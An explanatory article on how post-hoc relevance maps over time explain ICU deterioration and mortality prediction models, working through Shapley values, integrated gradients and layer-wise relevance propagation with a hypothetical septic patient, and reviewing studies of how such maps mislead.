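# Relevance displays over time in critical care: how clinicians read model explanations and whether they help judge a patient's course

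## Predicting deterioration and explaining the prediction

Intensive care units treat people whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and they collect more measurements on each patient than one person can follow. Researchers have trained machine-learning models on these measurements to estimate the risk that a patient will develop sepsis (a reaction to infection in which the body injures its own organs), go into kidney failure, or die within a set number of hours. Many of these models come with an explanation, often a chart showing which measurements and hours raised or lowered the estimate. Developers hope that clinicians will use the explanation to decide how seriously to take the estimate.

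### Twelve hours at one bedside

A hypothetical patient, a 67-year-old woman, has pneumonia and sepsis. She has had antibiotics since the early morning, and at nine the team gives her a litre of intravenous fluid. She also receives norepinephrine, a vasopressor that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels.

| | 08:00 | 14:00 | 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic / mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 98 / 62 | 108 / 68 | 112 / 70 |
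| Heart rate (per minute) | 104 | 100 | 98 |
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Oxygen in the air she breathes | 28% | 35% | 45% |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.4 | 38.1 | 37.9 |
| Lactate (mmol/L; high when tissues are short of oxygen) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Urine in the past hour (mL) | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

By evening, her norepinephrine dose has more than quadrupled to raise her mean pressure by 8 mmHg, she needs far more oxygen to reach the same saturation, and her urine output has dropped by more than half. Her lactate fell after the fluid and then stopped falling. At the bedside, the doctor also finds cool hands and mottled skin over the knees, which are not in the table. Someone who saw only the vital signs might think she was a little better, because her pressure is up, her heart is slower and her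 fever has nearly gone.

A patient's trajectory is her course over hours, judged from measurements, treatment and response together. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes managing such trajectories as the core activity of healthcare professionals. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024), intensive care nurses and resident doctors in Bristol described their work in similar terms. They look for trends more than single values, know that a textbook blood pressure is abnormal for some patients, and want to look at the patient from the end of the bed. A doctor who is unsure whether more fluid will help may give a small amount and watch, because, as one clinician said in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and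 colleagues, 2026), "response to treatment is diagnostic information."

The team treating the woman in the table faces a hard choice at 20:00. More fluid might support her circulation, or might collect in her lungs, which are already getting worse. A diuretic would remove fluid but could lower her blood pressure. The team might also suspect that the antibiotics aren't working against the infection, or that she has a second one.

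### From early warning scores to dynamic prediction

Hospitals had tools for spotting decline long before machine learning. An early warning score turns routine observations into a single number, and staff respond when it crosses a threshold. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) on general wards. A nurse looks up the points for each observation in a table and adds them up. The woman above would score 9 at 08:00: two points each for her breathing rate, her systolic pressure and being on oxygen, and one each for saturation, pulse and temperature. At 20:00 she would score 6, because her pressure and temperature no longer earn any points. The usual threshold for an emergency response is 7, so she has dropped below it while getting sicker. NEWS doesn't include norepinephrine or urine, and it gives two points for any amount of extra oxygen. These gaps matter much less on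 a general ward, where hardly anyone receives norepinephrine.

Such scores are attractive because anyone can see where the points came from. Developers designed most of them to be calculated by hand at the bedside, according to *Prediction of Acid-Base and Potassium Imbalances in Intensive Care Patients*. Intensive care also has its own severity scores, such as APACHE and SAPS II, which include laboratory results. In *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) object that most of these traditional scores use only values from admission and so miss later changes. The loss may be large, because deterioration may begin six to eight hours before an acute collapse, according to *Accessing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making*. That is enough time to intervene if somebody notices, but an alarm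 on one abnormal value may not be enough to alert them.

Dynamic prediction is meant to use those hours by recalculating the risk estimate repeatedly during the stay as new data arrive. *DeepSOFA* (2018), an early example, updated a severity estimate every hour. Britsch and colleagues' system estimates the risk of dying in intensive care within the next 48 hours. It updates the estimate once a day because many laboratory results arrive no more often than that.

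To capture a patient's trajectory, a model needs some record of the past among its inputs, however often it updates. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients, one declining and one recovering, whose measurements match at one moment. A model given only those measurements must assign both the same risk, though one patient is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. Hourly updates would have the same flaw if each used only the current measurements. From the second day on, Britsch and colleagues add the change in each measurement since the previous day, which raises the number of inputs from 131 to 248. Other models use the whole series of recent values.

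### What a relevance map looks like

Nobody can trace by eye how 248 inputs produce a prediction, as a nurse can trace the points in a NEWS score. A post-hoc explanation is meant to restore some of this traceability by applying a separate calculation to a model that is not interpretable on its own. The calculation gives each input, say lactate at 14:00, a relevance score that measures how far it moved the model's output up or down. This movement is measured from the output for a baseline input, a reference patient with, for instance, average values throughout. The next section gives the formulas. A relevance map plots the scores with variables on one axis and time on the other.

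The model in *ISeeU* (2019), for example, predicts death from 22 variables over the first 48 hours in intensive care, so the map for one patient has 22 rows, 48 columns and 1,056 cells. Red cells mark values that raised the predicted risk of death, and blue cells mark values that lowered it. For a 20-year-old patient with a 58 percent predicted risk of death, the rows for the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside measure of consciousness) were strongly red overall and the row for age was strongly blue. If a variable raised the risk at some hours and lowered it at others, its total can be close to zero, and only the hourly map shows that it affected the prediction.

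Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, describe a Danish system that predicts sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. Its display shows the ten most relevant measurements over the past 24 hours as rows of dots. The size of a dot shows its relevance, and its colour shows the measured value, from blue for very low to red for very high. In their example, a patient with a 76.2 percent risk of sepsis, the top rows are breathing rate, pulse and albumin, a blood protein. The dots for breathing and pulse grow towards the right-hand edge, although the values hardly rise, because the model gave more weight to recent readings. Red means "raised the risk" in *ISeeU* but "high reading" in the Danish system, so anyone who moved from one display to the other would have to relearn the colours.

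*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) points out that a dynamic model also produces a new map with every prediction. An hourly model would have produced thirteen maps for the woman in the table between 08:00 and 20:00. Suppose the last map accompanies a risk of 34 percent, up from 18 percent in the morning. In that map, the norepinephrine row is deep red from early afternoon, the urine output row gets redder towards evening, and the temperature row is pale blue.

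### Three questions for one display

A doctor looking at that map may want to know why the model gave 34 percent, what is wrong with the patient, or whether to act. The map explains only the model's output. If the calculation is sound, the norepinephrine dose raised that output more than anything else did.

The red norepinephrine row does little to explain what is wrong with the patient. The dose records how staff treated low blood pressure, and the row would be just as red whether the pressure had fallen because of bleeding, a failing heart or too much sedation. The doctor must still work out the cause from the examination, the history and perhaps an ultrasound of the heart.

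The map could do harm if someone took it literally as a guide to action. Turning the norepinephrine down might lower the score, because patients on high doses died more often in the records that trained the model, but it would also lower her blood pressure. The score estimates what tends to happen to patients like her under the care those hospitals gave. Choosing between fluid and a diuretic requires a different estimate, of what would happen to her under each. The choice of action also depends on matters outside the model: whether the aim is full treatment or comfort, which the nurses in Bristol stressed, and whether a suitable bed is free.

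*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. In one model, built on a great many unselected variables from intensive care records, a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The visit explains the model's score very well, but it doesn't identify a failing organ, and preventing it would not help the patient.

Sometimes one answer serves for all three questions. If the map marks a dangerously high potassium result that nobody has read yet, that cell explains the score, and a doctor who knows what potassium does to the heart can infer from it both the problem and the need for urgent treatment. Lauritsen and colleagues argue that clinicians intervene once they understand which measurements caused a high score. Their argument fits NEWS, whose few inputs are nearly all signs that a clinician can examine directly.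 It is less obvious for a model whose most relevant input may be a drug dose.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and reliance

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The priest's visit is a faithful explanation if the model used it, however odd it looks. A map that marks a high lactate value would seem plausible to intensive care doctors, but it would be unfaithful if the model had responded to how often staff ordered the test.

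Plausibility depends on the viewer, and researchers can measure it by asking users. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can simply read off what a large model computes. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the problem as open. *TIMING* (2025), which presents a method for calculating relevance over time, reports, as one of its checks, that lactate stood out in patients whose deaths the model had predicted, as medical knowledge would suggest. This supports the plausibility of the maps but does not establish their faithfulness, because a bad enough explanation method could produce the same maps for a model that ignored lactate.

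The other pair, trust and reliance, describes clinicians. Trust is the confidence they state or feel in a system, and reliance is what they do with its output. The two can differ, since people may ignore a system they praise or follow one they complain about. One doctor in Bristol told Clark and colleagues that a list of supporting factors would earn more trust than a bare statement that a patient could leave intensive care. This is evidence about trust, but assessing reliance would require a record of which patients the doctor discharged when shown the list and when not.

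Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. Suppose the doctor at 20:00 intends to call a senior colleague, sees a low risk score with reassuring blue cells along temperature and heart rate, and waits until morning while the woman gets worse. To detect this, a researcher has to know whether the advice was good. According to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), earlier evaluations often studied the model's output alone or measured how far clinicians accepted advice regardless of its quality.

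### What explanations are supposed to achieve

Developers and clinicians make three main claims for explanations, and Lauritsen and colleagues make all of them. One is that explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors. To do so, an explanation must be faithful to the model and look different when the model is wrong. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the useful ones. For catching errors this is nearly right, since a map that always looks sensible gives no warning. Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors requires mixing cases in which researchers know the prediction is wrong with cases in which they know it is right, and showing some clinicians the map and others only the score. Both kinds of case are needed because the map might lead clinicians to reject more wrong predictions and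 just as many more correct ones, which would show only that it made them more suspicious.

The second claim is that a map directs attention, so that a busy doctor sees the falling urine output sooner. A fair test would compare the map with a plain chart that marks abnormal values and trends, which might work equally well without a model, and measure whether clinicians find real problems that they would otherwise have missed or found later. Researchers would also need to check what clinicians overlook when they use the map, including signs it doesn't show, such as the mottled knees.

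The third is acceptance, because clinicians will not use a score that they cannot understand. Abgrall and colleagues describe doctors who hesitate over opaque advice because they are responsible for the decision. Questionnaires can show that explanations make people more willing to use a system. But patients gain only if the advice is better than what the clinicians would have decided alone, so studies must also measure decisions, with good and bad advice counted separately. Abgrall and colleagues also set out a case against needing explanations at all. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing how it works, and a model with a strong enough record might earn acceptance in the same way.

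Getting doctors to accept a model's predictions can also conflict with helping them catch its errors, because a map that persuades them every time would never lead them to question a wrong prediction.

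## How a relevance score is calculated for each measurement and hour

### The record as a matrix

Developers arrange a patient's record as a matrix X with one row for each of K variables and one column for each of T time steps, so that X(k, t) is the value of variable k at time t. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* for a model that takes 55 variables from ward patients and predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. An hourly record of the woman with pneumonia, from 08:00 to 20:00, would have 13 columns, and its entry for lactate at 14:00 would be 2.4. An explanation method returns a second matrix of the same shape, in which φ(k, t) is the relevance score of X(k, t), and a relevance map shows this second matrix in colour.

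The entries are processed versions of the bedside measurements. Lauritsen and colleagues average all readings of a variable within the same hour, so systolic pressures of 80 at 14:05 and 120 at 14:50 become a single 100. Staff measure lactate only every few hours, and many developers fill the gaps by carrying the last result forward, so the method also scores lactate values for hours when nobody measured it.

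Most methods are additive, which means that the scores account for the whole difference between the patient's output and the baseline's:

sum of all φ(k, t) = f(X) − f(B)

f is the model and B is the baseline input, a matrix of the same shape. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this property completeness. If the baseline patient has a risk of 10 percent and the woman has 34 percent, the scores add up to 24 percentage points. Some calculations instead use the network's raw output, before the last step converts it to a probability. On the usual logistic scale, the same difference is 1.53, and a cell's score of 0.5 does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points.

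Completeness fixes the sum of the relevance scores, but Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation divide that sum among the cells in different ways.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on it. For a patient record, the players are the cells and the winnings are the difference in output. The calculation goes like this:

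1. Start with the baseline in every cell.
2. Put the cells in a random order.
3. Following that order, replace each baseline value with the patient's own value, and note how much the output changes each time.
4. Repeat for every possible order, and average the changes for each cell.

As a formula, the score of cell i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where d = K × T is the number of cells, S runs over every group of cells that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the cells in S hold the patient's values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the cells in S come before i in a random order.

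Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive explanation satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. This guarantee depends on first deciding what "absent" means. One option is to fill the absent cells with values from other patients, but this can produce impossible combinations. If the woman keeps her systolic pressure of 112 and receives someone else's mean pressure of 115, the model has to score a patient whose average pressure exceeds her peak. The other option is to estimate the absent values from those still present. This keeps the patient realistic, but a variable that the model ignores can then receive a score because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Measurements on one patient are hardly ever independent of each other, and according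 to Sarpong and Commey, the two options give the same scores only when the inputs are independent. They want every paper to name the version it calculated.

The exact calculation for d cells needs up to 2 to the power d inputs, and Sarpong and Commey put its practical limit at about 20 cells. The Danish early warning system of Lauritsen and colleagues has 33 variables and 24 hours, or 792 cells, so the number of inputs could have 239 digits. Software therefore samples some of the orders or uses Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for a sample of partly replaced inputs. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes a variant called TimeSHAP, which groups time steps. These methods need only the model's output for altered inputs, so they work for any kind of model. For models built from decision trees,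 a special algorithm calculates exact values quickly.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how steeply the output rises when one input increases slightly. Taking the gradient only at the patient's values fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a model's risk rises with lactate up to 4 mmol/L and then stays flat. At a lactate of 6 mmol/L the gradient is zero, so the cell would get no relevance even though lactate had raised the risk a great deal.

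Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the patient. The method moves all the cells together in a straight line, so that halfway along, each value lies midway between the baseline's and the patient's. It calculates every cell's gradient at many points on the line, averages them, and multiplies the average by the distance that the cell has moved:

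φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The patient's value is xᵢ, the baseline value is bᵢ, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. In practice, 20 to 300 points between the two are enough to approximate the score. The model must have usable gradients, as neural networks do. Decision trees are unsuitable because their output changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

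Integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values even when both use the same baseline. For example, a model might output the smaller of two abnormality scores, so that it responds only when both are raised. If the baseline scores are 0 and 0 and the patient's are 1 and 3, the output is 1, and Shapley values assign half of it to each score. Integrated gradients assign all of it to the score of 1, because that score remains the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the patient's scores and so alone sets the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

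*TIMING* describes a problem with applying this calculation to data over time. Researchers commonly use zero as the baseline, so each point on the line between the baseline and the patient's record is the whole series shrunk in proportion. Halfway along, the series has the same rises and falls at half the size, so the calculation never tests how the model responds when the pattern itself is broken up. The shrunken series may also be unlike anything in the training data. *TIMING* instead keeps random stretches of the record at their real values while shrinking the others.

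### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, follows the network backwards. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the output. Every unit then divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

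Rᵢ←ⱼ = ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ ) × Rⱼ

In this formula, Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, aᵢ is the value unit i sent, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and h runs over the units that feed j. If a unit feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets back from them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the cells of the matrix.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and received contributions of +3 and −1. It passes back +3 and −1. If the contributions had been +3.0 and −2.9, their sum would be only 0.1, and the unit would pass back +60 and −58. Developers often add a small constant to the denominator to prevent such large values. Many variations like this are permitted because Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. These algorithms all need the network's weights and internal values,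 but they produce the whole map in a single backward pass.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gave the rules a firmer basis. The method starts from a root point, an input close to the patient's for which the output is zero. Each cell's relevance is its distance from the root point multiplied by the gradient there. Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so deep Taylor decomposition finds one for each unit separately. The propagation rule depends on where the root points are allowed to lie. One common rule passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so the unit in the example would pass back 2 and 0. Montavon and colleagues note that a map without negative values depends on the assumption that nothing in the input contradicts the prediction.

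| Method | What it needs from the model | Work for one map | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Outputs for altered inputs | Many runs, usually a sample | One reference patient or many |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 runs | A chosen reference patient |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | All weights and internal values | One forward and one backward pass | Zero in the original rule |
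| Deep Taylor decomposition | All weights and internal values | One forward and one backward pass | A root point for each unit |

### A rising lactate, worked through

Consider a model that looks at nothing except the change in lactate:

risk score = 0.5 × (lactate now − lactate earlier)

If a patient's lactate rises from 2 to 4, the model's score is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1. The baseline is a normal lactate of 1 at both times, which gives a model score of 0. The relevance scores then have to add up to 1, the difference between the two model scores.

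The later value is 3 above its baseline and has a weight of +0.5, so its relevance is +1.5. The earlier value is 1 above its baseline and has a weight of −0.5, so its relevance is −0.5. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores here, because in a linear model the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. On a map with the usual colours, the later cell is red and the earlier one is pale blue.

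The blue cell is correct. If the earlier lactate had been 1, the rise would have been steeper and the score would have been 1.5. But a doctor could easily take the cell to mean that a lactate of 2 was reassuring, when it was already higher than normal.

Changing the baseline changes the colours, although the patient, the model and the score are the same:

| Baseline lactate at both times | Earlier value (2) | Later value (4) | Sum |
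|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 4 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

With a baseline of 2, the earlier cell is blank, and with a baseline of 4, it carries all the relevance. Every row is valid, but each makes a different comparison. The baseline of 1 compares the patient with a healthy person, while the baseline of 2 compares her with how she would be if her lactate had not changed. The baseline of 3 is the root point nearest to this patient, so a deep Taylor calculation that uses the nearest root would give two equal red cells.

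With the baseline still at 1, a later lactate of 4 gets +1.5 whether it rose from 2, stayed at 4 or fell from 6. The model's score is 1 for the first patient, 0 for the second and −1 for the third, but the later cell is equally red in all three. Only the earlier cell differs, at −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The patient whose lactate didn't change has one strongly red and one strongly blue cell, whose values cancel out.

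So a model can respond to a trend without producing a map that shows it. The model subtracts one value from the other, but the map only has scores for the individual values, not for the difference between them. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that time series models respond to relations between values at different times, which a single importance score per value discards. This objection matters most to a clinician when the trend is the finding, as with the woman's falling urine output and rising norepinephrine.

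Developers can avoid this problem by making the change a separate input, as Britsch and colleagues do with daily differences. In the example, a row called "change in lactate" would hold +2 and, against a baseline of no change, would receive the entire +1.0. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) instead changes the explanation, breaking the series into higher-level components and scoring those. Both methods require someone to choose in advance which patterns get their own score.

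### Choosing a baseline for a patient

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition model. Intensive care data have no equally obvious baseline. A blood pressure of zero means the patient is dead, and although zero is a natural baseline for norepinephrine, patients receiving none are unusual in some units. If developers have rescaled every variable around its average, a baseline of zero represents an average patient, which few readers of the map would guess.

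Brown and colleagues use the median of 100 randomly chosen training patients. Their map therefore shows what makes a patient riskier than a typical ward patient. A problem that most of those 100 patients share may barely appear on it. Averaging over many baselines avoids dependence on a single one, but it makes the comparison harder to describe.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a baseline that a clinician might find more natural, a generated version of the same patient without the disease. On three sets of medical images, this baseline gave more faithful and more clinically relevant maps than the usual ones. A similar baseline for the woman with sepsis would need hourly values for a 67-year-old with the same chronic conditions but no infection. Whoever builds it would also have to decide whether that patient is receiving norepinephrine.

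### Two early systems

Two Danish groups published maps or charts of this kind in 2020, with different methods and for different patients.

Lauritsen and colleagues used data from 163,050 hospital admissions of 66,288 adults from four municipalities between 2012 and 2017. Most of these people were never in intensive care. Emergency doctors chose 27 laboratory results and six vital signs, to keep the explanations simple enough to discuss. A convolutional network, which passes small filters along the hours, used the past 24 hours of data to predict sepsis, acute kidney injury or acute lung injury. Because the records lacked the oxygen measurements needed to identify lung injury, its label was a treatment, the start of breathing support through a mask.

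The accuracy measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops the illness above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. At onset, the AUROC was 0.92 for sepsis, 0.88 for kidney injury and 0.90 for lung injury. A day earlier, it was 0.80, 0.79 and 0.84, respectively. These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because sepsis occurred in only 2.44 percent of admissions. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, averaged roughly 0.43 across alarm thresholds at the onset of sepsis and 0.08 a day earlier.

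The system calculates its explanations with deep Taylor decomposition, using the positive-only rule in the network's middle layers. The dots in the display can therefore be large or small but never negative, so a doctor can't see from them what lowered the risk. At the input layer, the system divides relevance according to squared weights, so the patient's measurements affect how much relevance arrives at this layer but not how each unit there splits it. The display for the woman with sepsis would also lack her three most worrying rows, because urine output, norepinephrine and extra oxygen are not among the 33 variables.

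Clinicians from an emergency department discussed the results during development, and specialists in emergency medicine inspected the explanations to judge their quality. Nobody tested whether doctors understood the display or made different decisions when using it. Lauritsen and colleagues suggest that future research compare how well clinicians understand different explanations.

In *Dynamic and explainable machine learning prediction of mortality*, Thorsen-Meyer, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) analysed 14,190 admissions to four intensive care units in the Capital Region of Denmark between 2011 and 2016. Every hour, a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one hour to the next, used 44 variables to update its estimate of the patient's risk of death within 90 days. About a third of the patients died within that time. The AUROC was 0.73 at admission, 0.82 after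 24 hours, 0.85 after 72 hours and 0.88 at discharge. At a fifth hospital, whose data were not used to train the model, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

The group used SHAP to show which variables drove the prediction at different times in the stay. In a commentary on the work, *Exploiting temporal relationships in the prediction of mortality*, Cosgriff and Celi (2020) thought this picture of changing importance was perhaps the work's most interesting contribution. They were less sure how a doctor would use the prediction. A rising risk might prompt a search for another infection or a talk with the family about the goals of care, but a 90-day estimate near the end of a stay seemed to them to serve neither purpose. The group was more hopeful in its abstract, proposing that the explanation lets clinicians see whether they can act on anything in the patient's state or care. The abstract reports no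 test with clinicians and describes the model as suitable for further validation.

The time axis means something different in each display. In the Danish early warning system, each prediction has one map, and the horizontal axis shows the hour of each measurement. The mortality model produces a new explanation with each prediction, and its chart shows how a variable's importance changes from one prediction to the next. A lactate peak at 14:00 on the Danish map means that the 14:00 result mattered to the current prediction, whereas on the mortality chart it means that lactate mattered to the prediction made at 14:00, possibly because of an earlier result. Charts like the mortality model's also reflect any instability in the explanation method, and *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* found maps that changed markedly between predictions five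 minutes apart.

### From scores to colours

Readers can interpret a red and blue map, like that of *ISeeU*, only if they know which outcome the colours refer to. In *TIMING*, the scores refer to whichever outcome the model predicts is more likely. A positive score therefore supports survival when the model predicts that the patient will survive, whereas on a map of mortality risk it would support a prediction of death. Many newer methods for time series report only the size of an effect, so their maps can't show its direction.

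Normalisation puts the scores on a common scale so that the colours are visible. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, scales them to between −1 and 1. If software does this separately for each patient, the map for someone with a 3 percent risk is as vivid as the map for someone with a 90 percent risk. Brown and colleagues subtract the average of all the scores and divide by their standard deviation. In one of their examples, the oxygen concentration at 25.8 hours after admission scored 4.5 standard deviations above the average cell. This method picks out unusual cells well, but zero now means an average effect instead of no effect. In the lactate example with a baseline of 2, the scores of 0 and +1.0 would become −1 and +1, so an early value that made no difference would seem to lower the risk.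 With hundreds of cells, the shift is usually much smaller.

Few screens have room for every variable. Brown and colleagues show the five with the largest scores in either direction, plus any that appear in the other explanations they compare. Lauritsen and colleagues show the ten with the highest average relevance over the window. Ranking by average favours variables with small but steady relevance. A row with a relevance of 2.4 for one alarming result and zero for the other 23 hours averages 0.1, so it ranks below a row with a steady 0.15. If scores have signs, the unchanged lactate of 4, with scores of −1.5 and +1.5, would average zero and drop off the screen. The hidden rows may together outweigh those on display, and a line giving their combined score would show this.

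The last choice is whether to show the measurements along with the scores. Lauritsen and colleagues' relevance scores are never negative, so they can show relevance by dot size alone and use colour for the measured value. Their colours run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all patients, so a blood pressure that is ordinary for the hospital but low for a patient with long-standing hypertension doesn't stand out. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* describes three displays designed to combine each measurement's history with its relevance, including a heatmap that encodes both. Such a display is harder to read because each cell has two meanings, but a doctor can see that lactate rose from 2 in the blue cell to 4 in the red one without inferring it from the colours.

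## Where relevance maps over time mislead

A relevance map can be computed correctly and still mislead a doctor about why a risk score rose. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian looked for such problems in the maps that accompany dynamic predictions in intensive care.

### Fourteen methods on two patients

Every five minutes, their model estimates the risk that a patient will go into circulatory failure within 12 hours. It uses 231 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, treatments and ventilator settings. Circulatory failure means a lactate above 2 mmol/L plus either a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with any vasoactive drug, such as norepinephrine. The woman with pneumonia would meet this definition in all three columns of her table. The model's AUROC was 0.97 on patients outside its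 training data, so poor predictions are unlikely to explain the problems with its maps.

Yadav and Subbian picked two patients who had complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure. Seven days contain 2,016 five-minute steps, so a map with 231 rows has 465,696 cells. Nine of their 14 explanation methods give a separate map for every prediction, so each of the nine produces about 939 million scores for one stay and one outcome. For these nine methods, they compared the maps from two consecutive steps in each patient.

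The maps differed sharply although they were only five minutes apart. Yadav and Subbian object that a patient already in circulatory failure would hardly change in that time. A doctor who looked at the display twice would see two different explanations for the same patient. The maps could still be faithful to the model if the model itself reacts to small fluctuations. To find out whether the explanation or the model is unstable, a researcher would have to compare the change in the maps with the change in the model's output.

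Methods based on gradients or SHAP also assigned most of the relevance to the current step and almost none to earlier hours. At 20:00, such a map would highlight the woman's norepinephrine dose but not its rise over the afternoon. The model may again be partly responsible, because a patient's latest lactate, blood pressure and drugs may be nearly all it needs to predict an outcome based on those three things.

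There is no agreed way to combine the maps. A doctor who asks what led up to an alarm over the past six hours would have 72 maps. Yadav and Subbian mention averaging the maps or merging them over a sliding window, but it isn't clear which would be right. Averaging would also let positive and negative scores cancel out.

Some methods that remove or shuffle inputs gave relevance to measurements taken after the prediction. The model is supposed to calculate each prediction only from data up to that moment, so changing a later value should have no effect and its relevance should be zero. Any colour on later measurements must come from the explanation software or from later data leaking into the model. RETAIN, which takes relevance from weights inside a network, gave nearly every variable high relevance once failure had begun. Someone reviewing the case the next day could mistake such colours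 for a warning that staff had missed.

Two patients are enough to show that these failures occur, but too few to estimate how often or to rank 14 methods. Yadav and Subbian also judged the maps by eye, although they could have measured how much each method's maps changed from one step to the next across the 5,069 stays in their test data. It is also unclear what the maps explain, because the chosen steps fall during circulatory failure, while the model's task covers only patients who are not yet in it. The work is meant for people who build and debug models, and no clinicians took part.

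### Different top factors for the same patient

Explanations without a time axis also conflict with one another. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) used records from the general wards of a Brisbane hospital to predict which adults would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. They built three models, explained each with a different method, and ranked the inputs by their total relevance across all patients.

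| Rank | Decision trees, SHAP | Logistic regression, coefficients | Neural network, deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic pressure | Number of systolic readings | Number of events measured |
| 4 | Number of vital signs recorded | Number of breathing-rate readings | Number of vital signs recorded |
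| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic pressure | Oxygen saturation |

Only oxygen saturation appears in all three lists. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) found that, for individual patients, the combinations of model and explanation method agreed on the top factor in 84 percent of ward cases, on the top two in 20 percent and on the top three in less than 3 percent. With models predicting children's readmission to hospital, agreement was 55 percent for the top factor and below 1 percent for the top two.

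The 84 percent may be too high. Among correct predictions, length of stay was the top factor in 37 percent of cases for the trees with SHAP, but in only 2.7 percent for the neural network with deep Taylor decomposition. If those percentages describe the same patients, the two combinations must have disagreed on the top factor for at least a third of them. SHAP explanations of the trees and of the neural network agreed on whether a factor raised or lowered the risk 99 percent of the time for the top factor, but only 86 percent for the top five and 58 percent over all inputs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

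Part of the disagreement comes from the models. Each combination pairs a different model with a method, so two conflicting explanations may each be faithful to its own model. When the group applied the same deep Taylor method to another kind of neural network, level of consciousness dropped from first place to below fifth.

Correlated measurements can also make models' explanations differ. Breathing rate, oxygen flow and oxygen saturation tend to change together, so one model may rely on the flow and another on the saturation. A doctor would probably look at the lungs in either case, so the clinician on the team advised against comparing exact ranks. It is harder to reconcile a list headed by length of stay with one headed by level of consciousness.

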